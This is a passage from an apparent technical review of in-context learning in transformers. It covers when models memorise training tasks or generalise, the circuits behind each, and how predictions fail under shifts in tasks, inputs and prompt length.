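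The pair-based general predictor is optimal for new chains, and the pair-based memorising predictor is optimal for training chains. All the networks began close to the general predictor based on single states. Networks trained on fewer chains than the lower threshold, about 94, then memorised, first using single-state frequencies and gradually moving to pairs. Those trained on more chains switched abruptly to the pair-based general predictor. Networks keep this predictor above the upper threshold, which the researchers estimate at about 7,000 chains.

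#### The circuits

To find out how the network computes each prediction, the researchers cut the connections between its components one at a time and measured how much the output changed. The pair-based general rule relies on an induction head, a circuit that spans both attention layers. At each position, the first layer records the previous state. The second layer finds the positions whose recorded state matches the current one and averages the states there. In the example, it finds B, C and B, the three states that followed an earlier A.

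The pair-based memorising rule uses what the paper calls a task recognition head. The first layer turns each adjacent pair into a vector, and the second layer averages these vectors over the sequence. The last feed-forward block makes a prediction from this average, called a task vector, and the current state. When the researchers replaced one sequence's task vector with that of a sequence from a different chain, the network predicted with that chain's transition probabilities.

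The type of circuit alone does not show whether a model has memorised. A reduced version of the network used a task vector with about 100 components, enough to hold every transition probability. After training on many chains, this vector also supported near-optimal predictions on new chains.

#### A race at the lower threshold

The lower threshold depends on which circuit learns faster. If the output is a weighted mixture of two circuits, training shifts weight to the one that currently predicts better. The other then receives smaller updates, so the circuit that predicts better early on can keep most of the weight even if the other would eventually have predicted better. Training on more chains favours the induction head because it slows only memorisation.

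Two interventions confirmed this. Slowing the learning of the induction head, without changing what the network computes from given weights, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the last feed-forward block the identity of the current chain, which made memorising faster, raised the threshold about tenfold. At 94 chains, some of the 64 networks that differed only in their random seed formed the induction head early, and the rest had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

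#### Capacity at the upper threshold

The estimate of 7,000 comes from how long networks trained before they began to memorise. This time grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. The researchers also measured the fraction of its chains that each network memorised, and extending that trend gave zero at about 5,000 chains. Both figures are extrapolations, since no finite run can show that a network will never memorise.

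They attribute the upper threshold to limited capacity. In the reduced network, the number of chains at which memorising stopped helping grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, for vectors with fewer than about 100 components. Removing a hidden layer from the block that decodes the vector cut this number to a tenth, while adding a layer to the part that builds the vector had almost no effect. The network therefore has more difficulty turning a task vector into the right probabilities than telling the chains apart.

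### Models that generalise and later memorise

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to focus on the transience of in-context learning. Each training prompt showed eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by a query character. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the query, and every class kept one label throughout training. A model could therefore copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights.

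The researchers measured copying with test prompts that randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two classes. Accuracy on these prompts rose and then slowly declined over tens of millions of steps, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, so they missed the decline.

Deeper models lost the ability at a similar rate. The decline was slower with more classes, which leave fewer occasions to learn each label. A moderately uneven mix of common and rare classes delayed the decline, but with an extremely uneven mix the models never learned to copy. A penalty on large weights stopped the decline for as long as the researchers trained the models, which parallels the effect of weight decay in regression. The penalty helped when applied to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder, but not when applied only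 to the attention layers. This fits other evidence that networks store memorised facts in feed-forward layers.

#### Shared parts

The 2023 study described the final strategy as recall from the weights. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) found that it is a hybrid that also depends on the context. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers on prompts with two labelled characters and a query. The trained model could recall the query's training label only if that label appeared somewhere in the context, even if it was paired with the wrong character. When the context swapped the two characters' labels, the model still gave the label from training.

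The hybrid and the copying strategy share the second layer, which barely changed during the switch. In the first layer, attention moved from the previous token, which a copying circuit needs, to the current one. The researchers then trained a new network on prompts that only copying could solve. It learned quickly with the second layer of the finished hybrid model in place, but very slowly without it.

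That second layer might have kept traces of an earlier copying phase, so they repeated the test with layers from a model that had never been able to copy. These layers also helped if they were taken after between about 10 and 32 million training sequences. In this network, copying emerges quickly because the hybrid, which develops more slowly, supplies a part that copying needs.

Copying then fades because it is slightly less accurate. It has to match the query to a different drawing of the same character, whereas recall matches it to a fixed label. When the researchers put the identical drawing in the context, copying persisted to the end of training. It also persisted in a 12-layer model for as long as they trained it. This is good evidence that loss contributes to the decline, since removing the general strategy's disadvantage also prevented it.

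#### Transience without circuits

Transience also occurs in models that have no circuits to compete. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* studies kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between prompts and learns no internal features. As the number of training prompts grows, kernel regression fits successively more complicated polynomials of the numbers in the prompt:

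1. At degree one, it multiplies the query by the average training task.
2. At degree three, it adds terms of the form yᵢ(xᵢ·x), where (xᵢ, yᵢ) is an example and x is the query. Their sum gives a rough estimate of the current task, much like that of linear attention, and works for new tasks too.
3. At degree five and above, it adds terms that depend on finer statistics of the task list, such as skewness at degree five and kurtosis at degree seven. These pull the estimate towards the stored tasks.

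A normal distribution has no skewness or excess kurtosis, so cutting off the memorising predictor after degree three leaves approximately the general predictor for normally distributed tasks. This explains why an underfitted model answers new tasks well, rather than just answering old ones poorly. It also explains why transformers memorised later, or not at all, when researchers reduced the kurtosis of a list of 256 tasks.

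Training on only four tasks can produce the general rule. The researchers trained a network with fixed random features on four tasks in three dimensions. The tasks had a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction, which puts them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With 96 examples per prompt, the network predicted almost perfectly on new tasks and had not memorised the original four after a billion prompts, although the theory implies that it eventually would.

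The theory covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and it describes transformers only roughly. With L examples in d dimensions, the degree-three terms recover a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the general solution, which is 64% for 16 examples in 8 dimensions. Transformers trained on long lists come much closer to ridge regression than these terms do. The paper conjectures that transformers learn a useful degree-five term, which would add another 21% in this example, earlier than a kernel would.

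### Simplicity, capacity or the order of learning

Explanations based on simplicity, limited capacity and the order of learning often make the same predictions. All three imply that training on more tasks favours the general rule, so the effect of task diversity cannot distinguish between them. Interventions that change one factor and hold the others fixed are more informative.

Slowing the induction head did not change the size of the network, the training chains or the final predictors, so the complexity of the two solutions and the network's capacity to store them stayed the same. The lower threshold still doubled, which suggests that the order of learning caused the change. A defender of the simplicity account could count the general rule as more complex because the intervention made it harder for this network to learn, but complexity would then mean little more than learning time, and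 the size of a compressed file could not measure it.

Comparing random seeds provides another test, because the loss-complexity formula gives a single answer for each list length and training time, whereas a race should lead some networks near the threshold to generalise and others to memorise. The 64 networks did split in this way. Nguyen and Reddy found a likely source of this variation in a classification task. The time their networks took to learn from the context varied widely between seeds, with a long tail of slow runs, while the time to memorise hardly varied. In their simplified model, the time to learn from the context depends exponentially on the starting value of one parameter.

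The kurtosis experiment is hard to explain by the length of the list. The two lists with reduced kurtosis were equally long and should compress to similar sizes, yet transformers memorised only the one that kept some kurtosis. The small difference in loss between the corresponding discrete predictors did not explain this either. A complexity measure based on polynomial degree would rank the two lists correctly, so the result is evidence against measuring simplicity by file size, but not against simplicity as an explanation.

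A race between particular circuits is not a complete explanation. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports transience in a one-layer transformer in the urn setting, where induction heads never form, and kernel regression has no circuits. A race also doesn't explain why the general solution, which appears first, later gives way to the memorising one. Every account attributes that change to the memorising solution's lower loss.

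Evidence on model size is mixed because extra capacity can favour either the general rule or the memorised one. Wider feed-forward layers made models memorise more, as one would expect if those layers store the tasks. But Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that wider internal vectors made copying last longer. When only one strategy could solve the prompts, the extra width consistently improved recall but not copying. They concluded that the extra width had reduced the competition for space between the two strategies rather than improved copying itself.

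The simplicity and capacity accounts differ most clearly on whether the general rule can last forever when the list of tasks is finite. Only the capacity account allows this. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* presents its regression results as refuting the claim by Raventós and colleagues that models above the threshold only move closer to ridge. With 256 and 512 tasks, its transformers approached both ridge and the discrete predictor during training, but they approached the discrete predictor faster.

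These results do not contradict the earlier measurements, in which the distance to ridge also shrank. How well the model predicts on new tasks depends on whether that distance eventually starts to grow. It did with 64 tasks, but with the longer lists it was still shrinking when training stopped at 100,000 steps.

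## Does a model handle tasks from a region it was never trained on?

Even a very large set of training tasks may cover only part of the possible tasks. A model can predict well on new tasks from that part and still fail on tasks from outside it.

### Training on part of a sphere

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied linear rules y = w·x in 10 dimensions. Each task vector w has length 1, so the possible tasks form the surface of a sphere. The training tasks come from a cap, which contains every point within a certain angle (the half-angle) of a fixed centre. A half-angle of 90° gives half the sphere, and 180° gives all of it.

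The researchers trained 12 transformers with ten layers each on caps with half-angles from 15° to 180°. Every prompt used a fresh task from the cap and contained 50 examples. They then tested each model on tasks from narrow bands at increasing angles from the cap's centre.

Without label noise, models trained on caps of less than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Models trained on larger caps had low and almost equal error at every angle, even near the point opposite the cap's centre. With a label noise variance of 0.25, this change happened at about 135°.

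The untrained region is smaller than these angles suggest. In 10 dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near the equator, so a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere and a 135° cap more than 99%. A 60° cap, which is too narrow for the model to generalise, covers only 6%. But coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the threshold was still about 120° in three dimensions, where a 120° cap covers just 75% of the sphere. The threshold was also the same for models with two, three and ten layers. By contrast, the number of training tasks that Raventós and colleagues found necessary roughly doubled with the dimension.

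Goddard and colleagues found similar transitions for other kinds of tasks. The threshold was about 135° for a classification task. For small nonlinear networks with 12 parameters, it was about 60° when all the parameters came from one sphere and about 135° when each layer's parameters came from a separate sphere. The researchers offer no theory that predicts these angles.

### Why the best predictor for the cap fails outside it

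The Bayes-optimal predictor for a cap works like the discrete Bayes predictor, except that it averages over every task in the cap. Tasks outside the cap have a prior probability of zero, so they get no weight, however well they fit the context. Goddard and colleagues conclude that the estimate always stays in the cap. Strictly, an average of different vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1, so the estimate lies inside the sphere, but it cannot cross the plane through the cap's rim. When a long context strongly favours one task in the cap, the estimate is close to that task.

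If the training tasks come from a 120° cap and the test task is 175° from its centre, every training task is at least 55° from the test task. A predictor that uses a task at angle a from the true one has an expected squared error of 2 − 2cos a, which is at least 0.85 for any task in the cap. A model that always answers zero has an error of 1. The trained transformer does far better than either, which is possible only because it has not learned the optimal predictor for its training distribution. Transformers that succeeded on new tasks after training on a finite list of tasks had not learned the optimal predictor for their training distribution either.

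Learning the optimal predictor would lower the training loss only slightly compared with least squares. Without noise, ten examples determine a task in 10 dimensions, so least squares is exact on the other 40 positions in the prompt, and knowledge of the cap can help only on the earlier ones. With noise, this knowledge helps somewhat however many examples the prompt contains. That may be why the threshold is higher with noise, though Goddard and colleagues did not test this explanation.

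They also report that models trained on caps of 45° or more beat the optimal predictor on tasks at 175°. For the narrower caps, that predictor is easy to beat, because the nearest task in a 45° cap is 130° away from such a test task, and using it gives an error of 3.3, more than three times the error of always answering zero.

#### The advantage of a narrow cap

Within their own training region, models trained on caps of up to about 90° beat least squares when the prompt had few examples. With a 15° cap, for instance, a model that ignores the context and always uses the cap's centre as its task vector has an error of at most 2 − 2cos 15° = 0.07. Least squares with five noiseless examples has an average error of 0.5, because it misses half of the squared length of w on average. After ten examples, least squares is exact, but the transformer trained on the 15° cap still made errors.

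Early in training, models trained on narrow caps seem to use an even simpler rule that depends only on the input component along the cap's centre. Goddard and colleagues trained one transformer normally on a 45° cap and another on the same kind of data with every input component perpendicular to the centre set to zero. The two models had similar losses at first, which suggests that the normal model was not yet using the perpendicular components. It learned to use them later.

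#### The number of tasks and their spread

In the experiments above, each prompt had a fresh task. The researchers also trained 480 transformers on fixed lists of 4 to 2,048 tasks from caps of all 12 sizes, to see how the spread and number of tasks interact. They tested each model on new tasks near the cap's centre and on new tasks 175° away, and counted a scaled error below 0.01 as good. The models fell into three groups.

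| Training tasks | New tasks near the centre | New tasks at 175° |
|---|---|---|
| Few | High error | High error |
| Many, from a narrow cap | Low error | High error |
| Many, from a wide cap | Low error | Low error |

The boundary of the last group was diagonal, so the number of training tasks a model needed depended on the width of the cap. When there were few training tasks, models trained on wide caps also did badly on new tasks near the centre. Goddard and colleagues suggest that the density of training tasks matters. Spreading a few training tasks over a wider region may therefore make a model worse at tasks it would otherwise have handled.

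### Training tasks that miss some directions entirely

Even a narrow cap contains tasks that vary in all ten directions. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied a single layer of linear attention trained on tasks that leave some directions out.

Their training tasks lie in a subspace, the set of all vectors that combine a few chosen directions. With r such directions, each task has r independent components of variance 1. The test tasks lie in another subspace with r dimensions, tilted by an angle θ from the first into directions that training never used. As training and test prompts become very long, the error approaches

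r sin²θ + σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. For r = 5 and no noise, the error is 1.25 at 30° and 5 at 90°. Always answering zero also gives 5.

As in Lu and colleagues' analysis, the trained layer discards the part of its estimate in directions absent from the training tasks. For a test task tilted by θ away from the training directions, that part accounts for a fraction sin²θ of the squared length.

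Kwon and colleagues then drew half of the training tasks from one subspace and half from a second, perpendicular one. No training task combined the two, so tasks at angles strictly between them had zero probability. But the trained layer keeps the directions of both subspaces, so it also keeps any combination of them, and the error approaches σ² at every angle between the two. For the extra error to stay below a chosen value δ, it is enough that the training prompts have more than

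(2(r + σ²) + 1) · (r/δ − 1)

examples and the test prompts are at least as long. With r = 5, no noise and δ = 0.5, a tenth of the error of always answering zero, this is 99 examples. For K perpendicular subspaces, K replaces the 2 in the formula.

The benefit comes from the additional directions rather than from the division into two subspaces. In a later paper, *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), the same group states the condition that the test tasks must lie in the span of the training subspaces, meaning that they are combinations of the training directions. When the test tasks tilt by an angle θ out of a span with q dimensions, the error is q sin²θ + σ², regardless of how the training tasks were divided within the span. This is an extreme case of the covariance theory of Letey and colleagues, in which the training tasks have no variance in some directions.

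#### Tests on transformers

A six-layer GPT-2 model gave the same results in 20 dimensions with r = 5. When trained on two subspaces, it had almost no error at any angle between them, given enough examples. Its error was close to what the formula predicts when it was trained on only one.

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained transformers on 20-dimensional problems in which either the inputs or the task vectors lay in a random 10-dimensional subspace. The models failed when test prompts included directions outside that subspace, although least squares solved those prompts. The researchers conclude that the transformers had not learned least squares, even though they had approximated it on prompts like those in training.

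Goddard and colleagues suggest that these failures occur because perpendicular tasks have zero similarity, measured by inner product. But models trained on wide caps handle tasks opposite the cap's centre, which have an inner product of −1 with it. The failures are better explained by directions missing from training, since even tasks opposite the centre vary only in directions that occur in training.

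#### Covering every direction is not always enough

The caps also show a limit of the subspace theory. Even a 15° cap spans all ten directions, so linear attention trained on it should handle the whole sphere if the prompts are long enough, but the transformers trained on narrow caps did not.

The difference may lie in what each architecture can represent. Suppose each training task lies in one of two perpendicular subspaces and the labels have a little noise. Given a long context, the Bayes-optimal predictor selects the subspace that fits better and returns a task from it. If the test task lies halfway between the subspaces, this predictor therefore misses about half of the task vector's squared length. Linear attention has a single matrix and cannot select a subspace based on the context, which is why it succeeds on tasks between the two. A deeper transformer can use its estimate of the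 task differently depending on the context, so it can specialise to the training tasks. Transformers trained on narrow caps did specialise, but GPT-2 trained on two subspaces did not.

### Choosing between families of functions

So far, every shifted task has followed a linear rule, except those in the small nonlinear networks. In an early Google DeepMind study of other shifts, *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni trained transformers on mixtures of function families, such as dense linear rules with 20 nonzero weights and sparse ones with only two.

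After 16 examples, a transformer trained on an even mixture of sparse and dense rules did about as well on each family as a transformer trained on that family alone, so having to infer the family reduced its accuracy very little. Inferring the family is useful because a method that exploits sparsity needs fewer examples to learn a sparse rule. For rules with about four nonzero weights, which belong to neither family, the mixture model's predictions lay between those of the two single-family models. A predictor that gave weight to both known families would also average their answers, so the mixture model may not have learned a new family.

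The specialists were much less flexible. The transformer trained only on sparse rules did poorly on dense ones, although both are linear. The sparse rules lie in 190 two-dimensional subspaces, one for each pair of inputs, which together span all 20 dimensions. The transformer's poor performance despite this is further evidence that the span condition for linear attention does not hold for transformers in general.

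Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a model on straight lines and on cosine waves of varying frequency to test whether it could combine the two families. It fitted examples from either family well. Given examples from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, it made reasonable predictions if one part dominated. If both parts contributed substantially, its predictions were erratic and did not follow the examples.

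They also tested unusual frequencies. The average training frequency was 1, and only about 100 of the billion training prompts had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The models did well on fairly rare frequencies but failed on the extreme ones. The researchers concluded that in-context learning may depend more on how well the training data cover the space of functions than on a general ability to extrapolate.

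#### Fitting the wrong kind of function

In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied what a model does with an unfamiliar function. They trained a separate GPT-2 model on each of three families of functions with 20-dimensional inputs, then tested each model on all three. The families were linear functions, quadratic functions (weighted sums of the squared input coordinates) and small neural networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero.

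Each model reached almost zero error on new functions from its own training family. On the other families, its error approached the error obtained by using gradient descent to fit a function from its training family to the context. A model trained on linear functions therefore behaves roughly as if it were fitting the best linear function to the examples it receives. Given the examples (1, 1) and (2, 4) from y = x², the best slope is (1 · 1 + 2 · 4)/(1² + 2²) = 1.8, which gives 5.4 instead of 9 for the query 3. More examples would improve the estimate of the slope, but the error would remain because no straight line fits the curve.

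A peak in the error supports this interpretation. When the models trained on linear and quadratic rules received an unfamiliar function, their error rose sharply at 20 examples. This is the double descent seen in linear regression, where the error peaks when the number of examples equals the number of weights.

The researchers next trained one model on all three families and tested it on square roots, cubic functions, sums of linear and quadratic rules, and networks with sigmoid units, which are smoother than ReLU units. On each test, the specialist trained on ReLU networks had the lowest error of the three specialists, and the new model's error was close to it. They report that more varied training tasks from the same families did not help with functions outside those families.

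#### How the context selects a family

Wang and colleagues explain this selection with a model in which training tasks come from several groups, each with its own typical inputs and its own typical linear rule. The optimal prediction is a weighted average of one estimate per group. For two groups A and B, the ratio of their weights is

(π_A/π_B) · exp(Ψ_inputs + Ψ_rule),

where π_A and π_B are the groups' shares of the training data. Ψ_inputs is positive if the context inputs are closer to A's typical inputs, and Ψ_rule compares how well the two groups explain the labels. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, Ψ_rule is at least zero whenever A's typical rule has a lower error on the context than B's. If Ψ_rule is 2 and Ψ_inputs is zero, for example, the ratio rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

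The result holds for any test function, including one that belongs to neither group. The weights depend only on which group fits the context better, so a group can receive almost all the weight even if it fits badly. The discrete Bayes predictor has the same weakness, but here each group also adjusts its estimate to the context, so the prediction is not limited to a fixed list of tasks. The theory describes an optimal predictor for this mixture, so it applies to a trained transformer only as far as the transformer approximates that predictor.

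### New labels for a familiar rule

Language models can classify sentences by sentiment when the prompt replaces the labels "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", even though they have probably never seen these words used as sentiment labels. Wang and colleagues argue that a model can do this by applying a familiar rule rather than learning a new task. Under this rule, the model finds an example in the context with the same sentiment as the query and copies that example's label.

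They reproduced this in a GPT-2 model with an artificial vocabulary in which every word is a numbered vector. For an input x, the label is the word with the number

floor(0.4 · w·x) + s,

where floor rounds down to a whole number. The task vector w and the offset s stay the same within a prompt and change between prompts. If 0.4 · w·x is 1.7 and s is 150, the label is word 151. Another prompt with s = 900 would use word 901 for the same value. The rule w plays the part of sentiment, and s determines which arbitrary words stand for each category.

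The researchers trained three models, with offsets from 100 to 200, 100 to 1,000 and 100 to 2,000. They then tested all three with offsets from 3,000 to 3,100, which produce labels that no model had seen in training. Only the model trained on the widest range did well, so the ability to copy unfamiliar labels came from training on many different labels.

A further test replaced the linear part of the rule with a quadratic one. All three models failed, even though the correct label was very likely to appear in the context. Training on a wider range of labels did not help. To copy the right label, a model has to identify which examples belong to the same category as the query, and these models could do this only with a linear rule.

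Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast in Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta. They assigned random words to ten labels using a random linear map. The model's accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. It was much higher when the prompt repeated the same ten word-label pairs, so that the model only had to copy. A GPT-2 model trained specifically on the random maps learned to solve them. The researchers take this as evidence that Llama failed because its training had not covered such a task, rather than because the task was too hard.

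Another of their tests is less convincing. They prompted Llama for the answer to a simple question, spelled backwards, such as a word's antonym with its letters reversed. Llama more often reversed the query word instead. The researchers attribute this to a preference for familiar tasks, but reversing the query also takes one fewer step than finding the answer and reversing it.

### Do models only select among trained families?

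*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) distinguishes between learning a new task from a prompt and recovering a task seen in training. Wang and colleagues place in-context learning between the two. They argue that a model selects the most suitable family of functions from training and then fits a function from that family to the examples. They accept that it can learn new functions within a family, such as a line with a new slope, but not a new family.

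The claim depends on what counts as a family. ReLU networks can approximate a wide range of functions, so a model that fits one to cubic data may predict quite well. One could describe this as selecting a family from training or as learning a new kind of function. The claim is easier to test with narrower families.

The claim is too optimistic for linear rules. Training on a narrow cap was not enough for the whole sphere, and training on sparse rules was not enough for dense ones. Both would have been enough if the transformers had selected the linear family and fitted the best linear rule, so the models learned something narrower than the family to which the researchers assigned their tasks.

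Other results suggest the claim is also too pessimistic. Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-2 on multiples of three cosine functions, cos(πx), cos(2πx) and cos(3πx), using only one function in each prompt. The model then predicted weighted sums of the three almost perfectly, though it had never seen a sum. A model trained only on the first function failed on these sums. They found the same pattern with Hermite polynomials, a standard set of polynomials of increasing degree.

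These successes seem to contradict the failure on sums of lines and waves. The results probably differ because the three cosines are fixed. Every sum of them has only three unknown weights, which a model can fit by linear regression. Yadlowsky and colleagues let the frequency vary, which makes the problem nonlinear. A model could use one method for lines and another for waves, and neither method would work on their sum.

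Sums of linear and quadratic rules combine 40 fixed quantities, the 20 inputs and their squares, so varying frequencies can't explain the result for these sums. By the span argument, a model should succeed on them with enough examples. Yet the model that Wang and colleagues trained on all three families did about as well on the sums as the specialist trained only on ReLU networks. This may be because 40 weights are harder to estimate than three, or because training on ReLU networks gave the model an easier alternative. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

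Models' internal representations also provide evidence that selection is not the only mechanism. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* reports that a single small transformer can both retrieve trained tasks and adapt to new ones. For trained tasks, its internal representation is a weighted average of stored task vectors. For new tasks, the representation lies in directions nearly perpendicular to those vectors, so no average of them could produce it.

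*Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026) reports a similar result for generating data points. The prompt contains points from an unknown distribution, and the transformer has to produce more points like them. When the prompt's points formed a smile-shaped curve that was absent from training, the model generated new points along that curve. It had evidently learned a method that works for unfamiliar shapes, much as least squares works for unfamiliar slopes.

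## Why do predictions fail when the inputs, the labels or the prompt length change?

A model can learn the right family of tasks and still fail when a prompt has larger inputs, labels on a different scale, or more examples than the prompts in training. One layer of linear attention shows how such failures arise, because there is an exact formula for its predictions after training.

### A matrix fixed in training

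Zhang and colleagues assume noiseless linear tasks with standard normal weights w and inputs from a normal distribution with covariance matrix Λ. Given M examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a query x, the layer predicts

ŷ = xᵀ A · (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ,

where A is a matrix learned in training. Because yᵢ = w·xᵢ, the average equals S w, where S = (1/M) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ is the covariance of the context inputs. The prediction is therefore

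ŷ = xᵀ A S w.

The layer's prediction equals the true answer x·w for every query and task only if A is the inverse of S. Least squares recalculates that inverse for each prompt, but the layer has to use the same A for every prompt.

The expected squared error for a given A is the average of tr(Λ(AS − I)(AS − I)ᵀ) over the training contexts. Setting its derivative to zero gives A = E[S] · E[S²]⁻¹. With N examples per training prompt, E[S] = Λ and E[S²] = Λ² + (Λ² + tr(Λ)Λ)/N, so

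A = ( Λ + (Λ + tr(Λ)I)/N )⁻¹.

Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow, which is training with infinitely small steps, reaches this solution from suitable starting weights. When the training prompts are long, A is close to Λ⁻¹, the inverse of the training covariance.

Changing only the query does not make predictions fail if the context is long and its inputs come from the training distribution. S is then close to Λ, so A and S cancel and the prediction is close to x·w for any x. Making the query a hundred times larger multiplies both the prediction and the correct answer by a hundred. Larger labels are also handled correctly, because the prediction is proportional to them. If the labels follow a curve, the prediction approaches that of the best linear fit. For y = x³ and standard normal inputs, that fit has slope 3.

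When the context inputs change, A and S no longer cancel. If every context input in a long prompt is twice as large, S becomes 4Λ and the prediction is four times the truth. Suppose the training inputs had variance 1 and the task is w = 3. Doubling the inputs raises the average of x·y over a long context from about 3 to about 12, so for the query 4 the layer returns 48 instead of 12. Its squared error is nine times that of a model that always predicts zero. Least squares still returns 12, because it divides by the average of x² in the same prompt.

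### Longer and shorter prompts

The matrix A also shrinks the estimate by an amount that depends on N, the length of the training prompts. With d-dimensional inputs and Λ = I, A multiplies the estimate by 1/(1 + (d + 1)/N), which is about 0.65 for 10 dimensions and 20 examples. As a test prompt grows without limit, S approaches the identity matrix, and the layer's prediction approaches about 0.65 times the true answer.

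This layer is at the global minimum of its training loss. At 20 examples, the shrinkage lowers its error from 0.55 to 0.35, measured as a fraction of the error from always answering zero. The table shows the effect of the same factor at other prompt lengths, in the same units.

| Examples in the test prompt | Layer trained with 20 examples | Layer trained at the test length | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
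| 5 | 1.04 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

With five examples, the layer shrinks the estimate too little, so it does worse than a model that always answers zero. With 200 examples, it shrinks the estimate too much.

Full transformers may also fail on long prompts because of their positional encodings, the learned vectors that mark each place in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 20-dimensional linear tasks with 40, 70 or 100 examples per prompt, and the error spiked when a test prompt was longer than the training prompts. They suspect the encodings because training updates the vector for the 150th place only if some training prompt is that long. In a longer test prompt, the model uses vectors that still have their random starting values. They could not explain why the spike was smaller for inputs with higher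 variance.

### Training on varied inputs

An obvious remedy is to vary the input distribution during training. Zhang and colleagues gave each training prompt its own covariance matrix, in which the variance λ in each direction came from an exponential distribution with mean 1. For long prompts, the best fixed multiplier is then

E[λ²] / E[λ³] = 2/6 = 1/3.

In a direction where a prompt's inputs have variance λ, the layer trained on varied inputs predicts λ/3 of the true answer. It is right only when λ is 3, and on average over prompts it predicts a third of the true answer. Training on varied inputs still helps, because on these prompts the layer's error is a third of the error of always answering zero, while a layer trained with identity covariance has three times the error of always answering zero. But more training of the same kind cannot remove the remaining error, because no single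 multiplier suits every prompt.

Zhang and colleagues tested full GPT-2 transformers on prompts whose inputs had random variances, including some with the variances scaled up. Models trained on inputs with identity covariance handled the random variances, which the linear layer cannot do, but failed when the variances were multiplied by 4 or 9. Models trained on random variances did better on the larger inputs, but were still less accurate than least squares when the variances were multiplied by 9.

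Depth is one likely reason for the difference. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) analyses linear attention with many layers. When all training prompts shared one covariance, the model learned a fixed correction for it and needed little depth if contexts were long. That correction failed when the covariance changed. When each training prompt had a randomly rotated covariance, the model learned a general form of gradient descent, which improves an estimate of w in small steps that reduce its error on the examples.

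Repeated gradient descent steps help because they can approximate the inverse of S for each prompt. Starting from zero, k steps of size η recover a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ of the signal in a direction with variance λ. Ten steps of size 0.3 recover 97% when λ is 1 and almost exactly 100% when λ is 4. Tripling the inputs raises λ from 1 to 9. Each step then overshoots by more than the last, and the estimate ends up about 200 times too large with the wrong sign. So a model that had learned a fixed step size could fail on inputs three times larger, even if it ran gradient descent perfectly.

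#### The optimal predictor tolerates new inputs

The optimal predictor for the training tasks can be wrong on tasks from outside the training region, but it can still be right when only the inputs change. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, show that for linear tasks with standard normal weights, ridge regression (or least squares if the labels have no noise) is optimal whatever the distribution of the inputs. This result holds only for prompts that can occur in training, but if the training inputs are normally distributed, they can take any value. A model that matched this optimal predictor on every prompt would therefore also handle shifted inputs.

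Trained models can predict poorly on unusual inputs because these are too rare in training to affect the loss. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz trained models on 10-dimensional inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, then moved the mean of every coordinate to 2 or to 4. A coordinate exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000 in training, but half the time after the larger shift. GPT-2-style transformers degraded gradually under the smaller shift and lost the ability to learn from the context under the larger one. Simpler networks that average a summary of each example did worse than the transformers under the smaller shift and also failed under the larger one. A model's rank on ordinary prompts did not predict its rank on shifted ones.

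### Polynomial regression beyond the training range

Naim and colleagues show experimentally how far a standard transformer falls short of their distribution-independent standard, which requires correct predictions for every function and query. They trained a separate 12-layer model on noiseless polynomials of each degree from 1 to 6, with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1. At test time they kept the inputs in that range but widened the range of the coefficients. They scored predictions only where the context already determined the polynomial, so least squares always had zero error.

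The results for straight lines are below. The third column gives the error as a fraction of the error from always answering zero.

| Coefficient range | Squared error | Relative error | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 (training) | 0.000009 | 0.00002 | 0 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 0.37 | 0 |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 0.65 | 0 |

The errors were similar for all six degrees. Naim and colleagues call the pattern a cliff, which fits the thousandfold jump in relative error when the range doubles, though the error rises more gradually after that. The predictions are still good enough for many purposes at twice the training range, but at ten times that range they are only somewhat better than no prediction.

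Predictions can fail even when the new inputs have the same magnitudes as the training inputs. A model trained on inputs from 0 to 1 was accurate on that range but failed on inputs from −1 to 0. The problem also occurred in a harder setting with 10-dimensional inputs, where each task was a random neural network with 100 hidden units. The relative error rose from 0.23 on ordinary prompts to 0.79 when the labels were ten times larger, and to 0.77 when the inputs were only three times larger.

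#### Outputs with a ceiling

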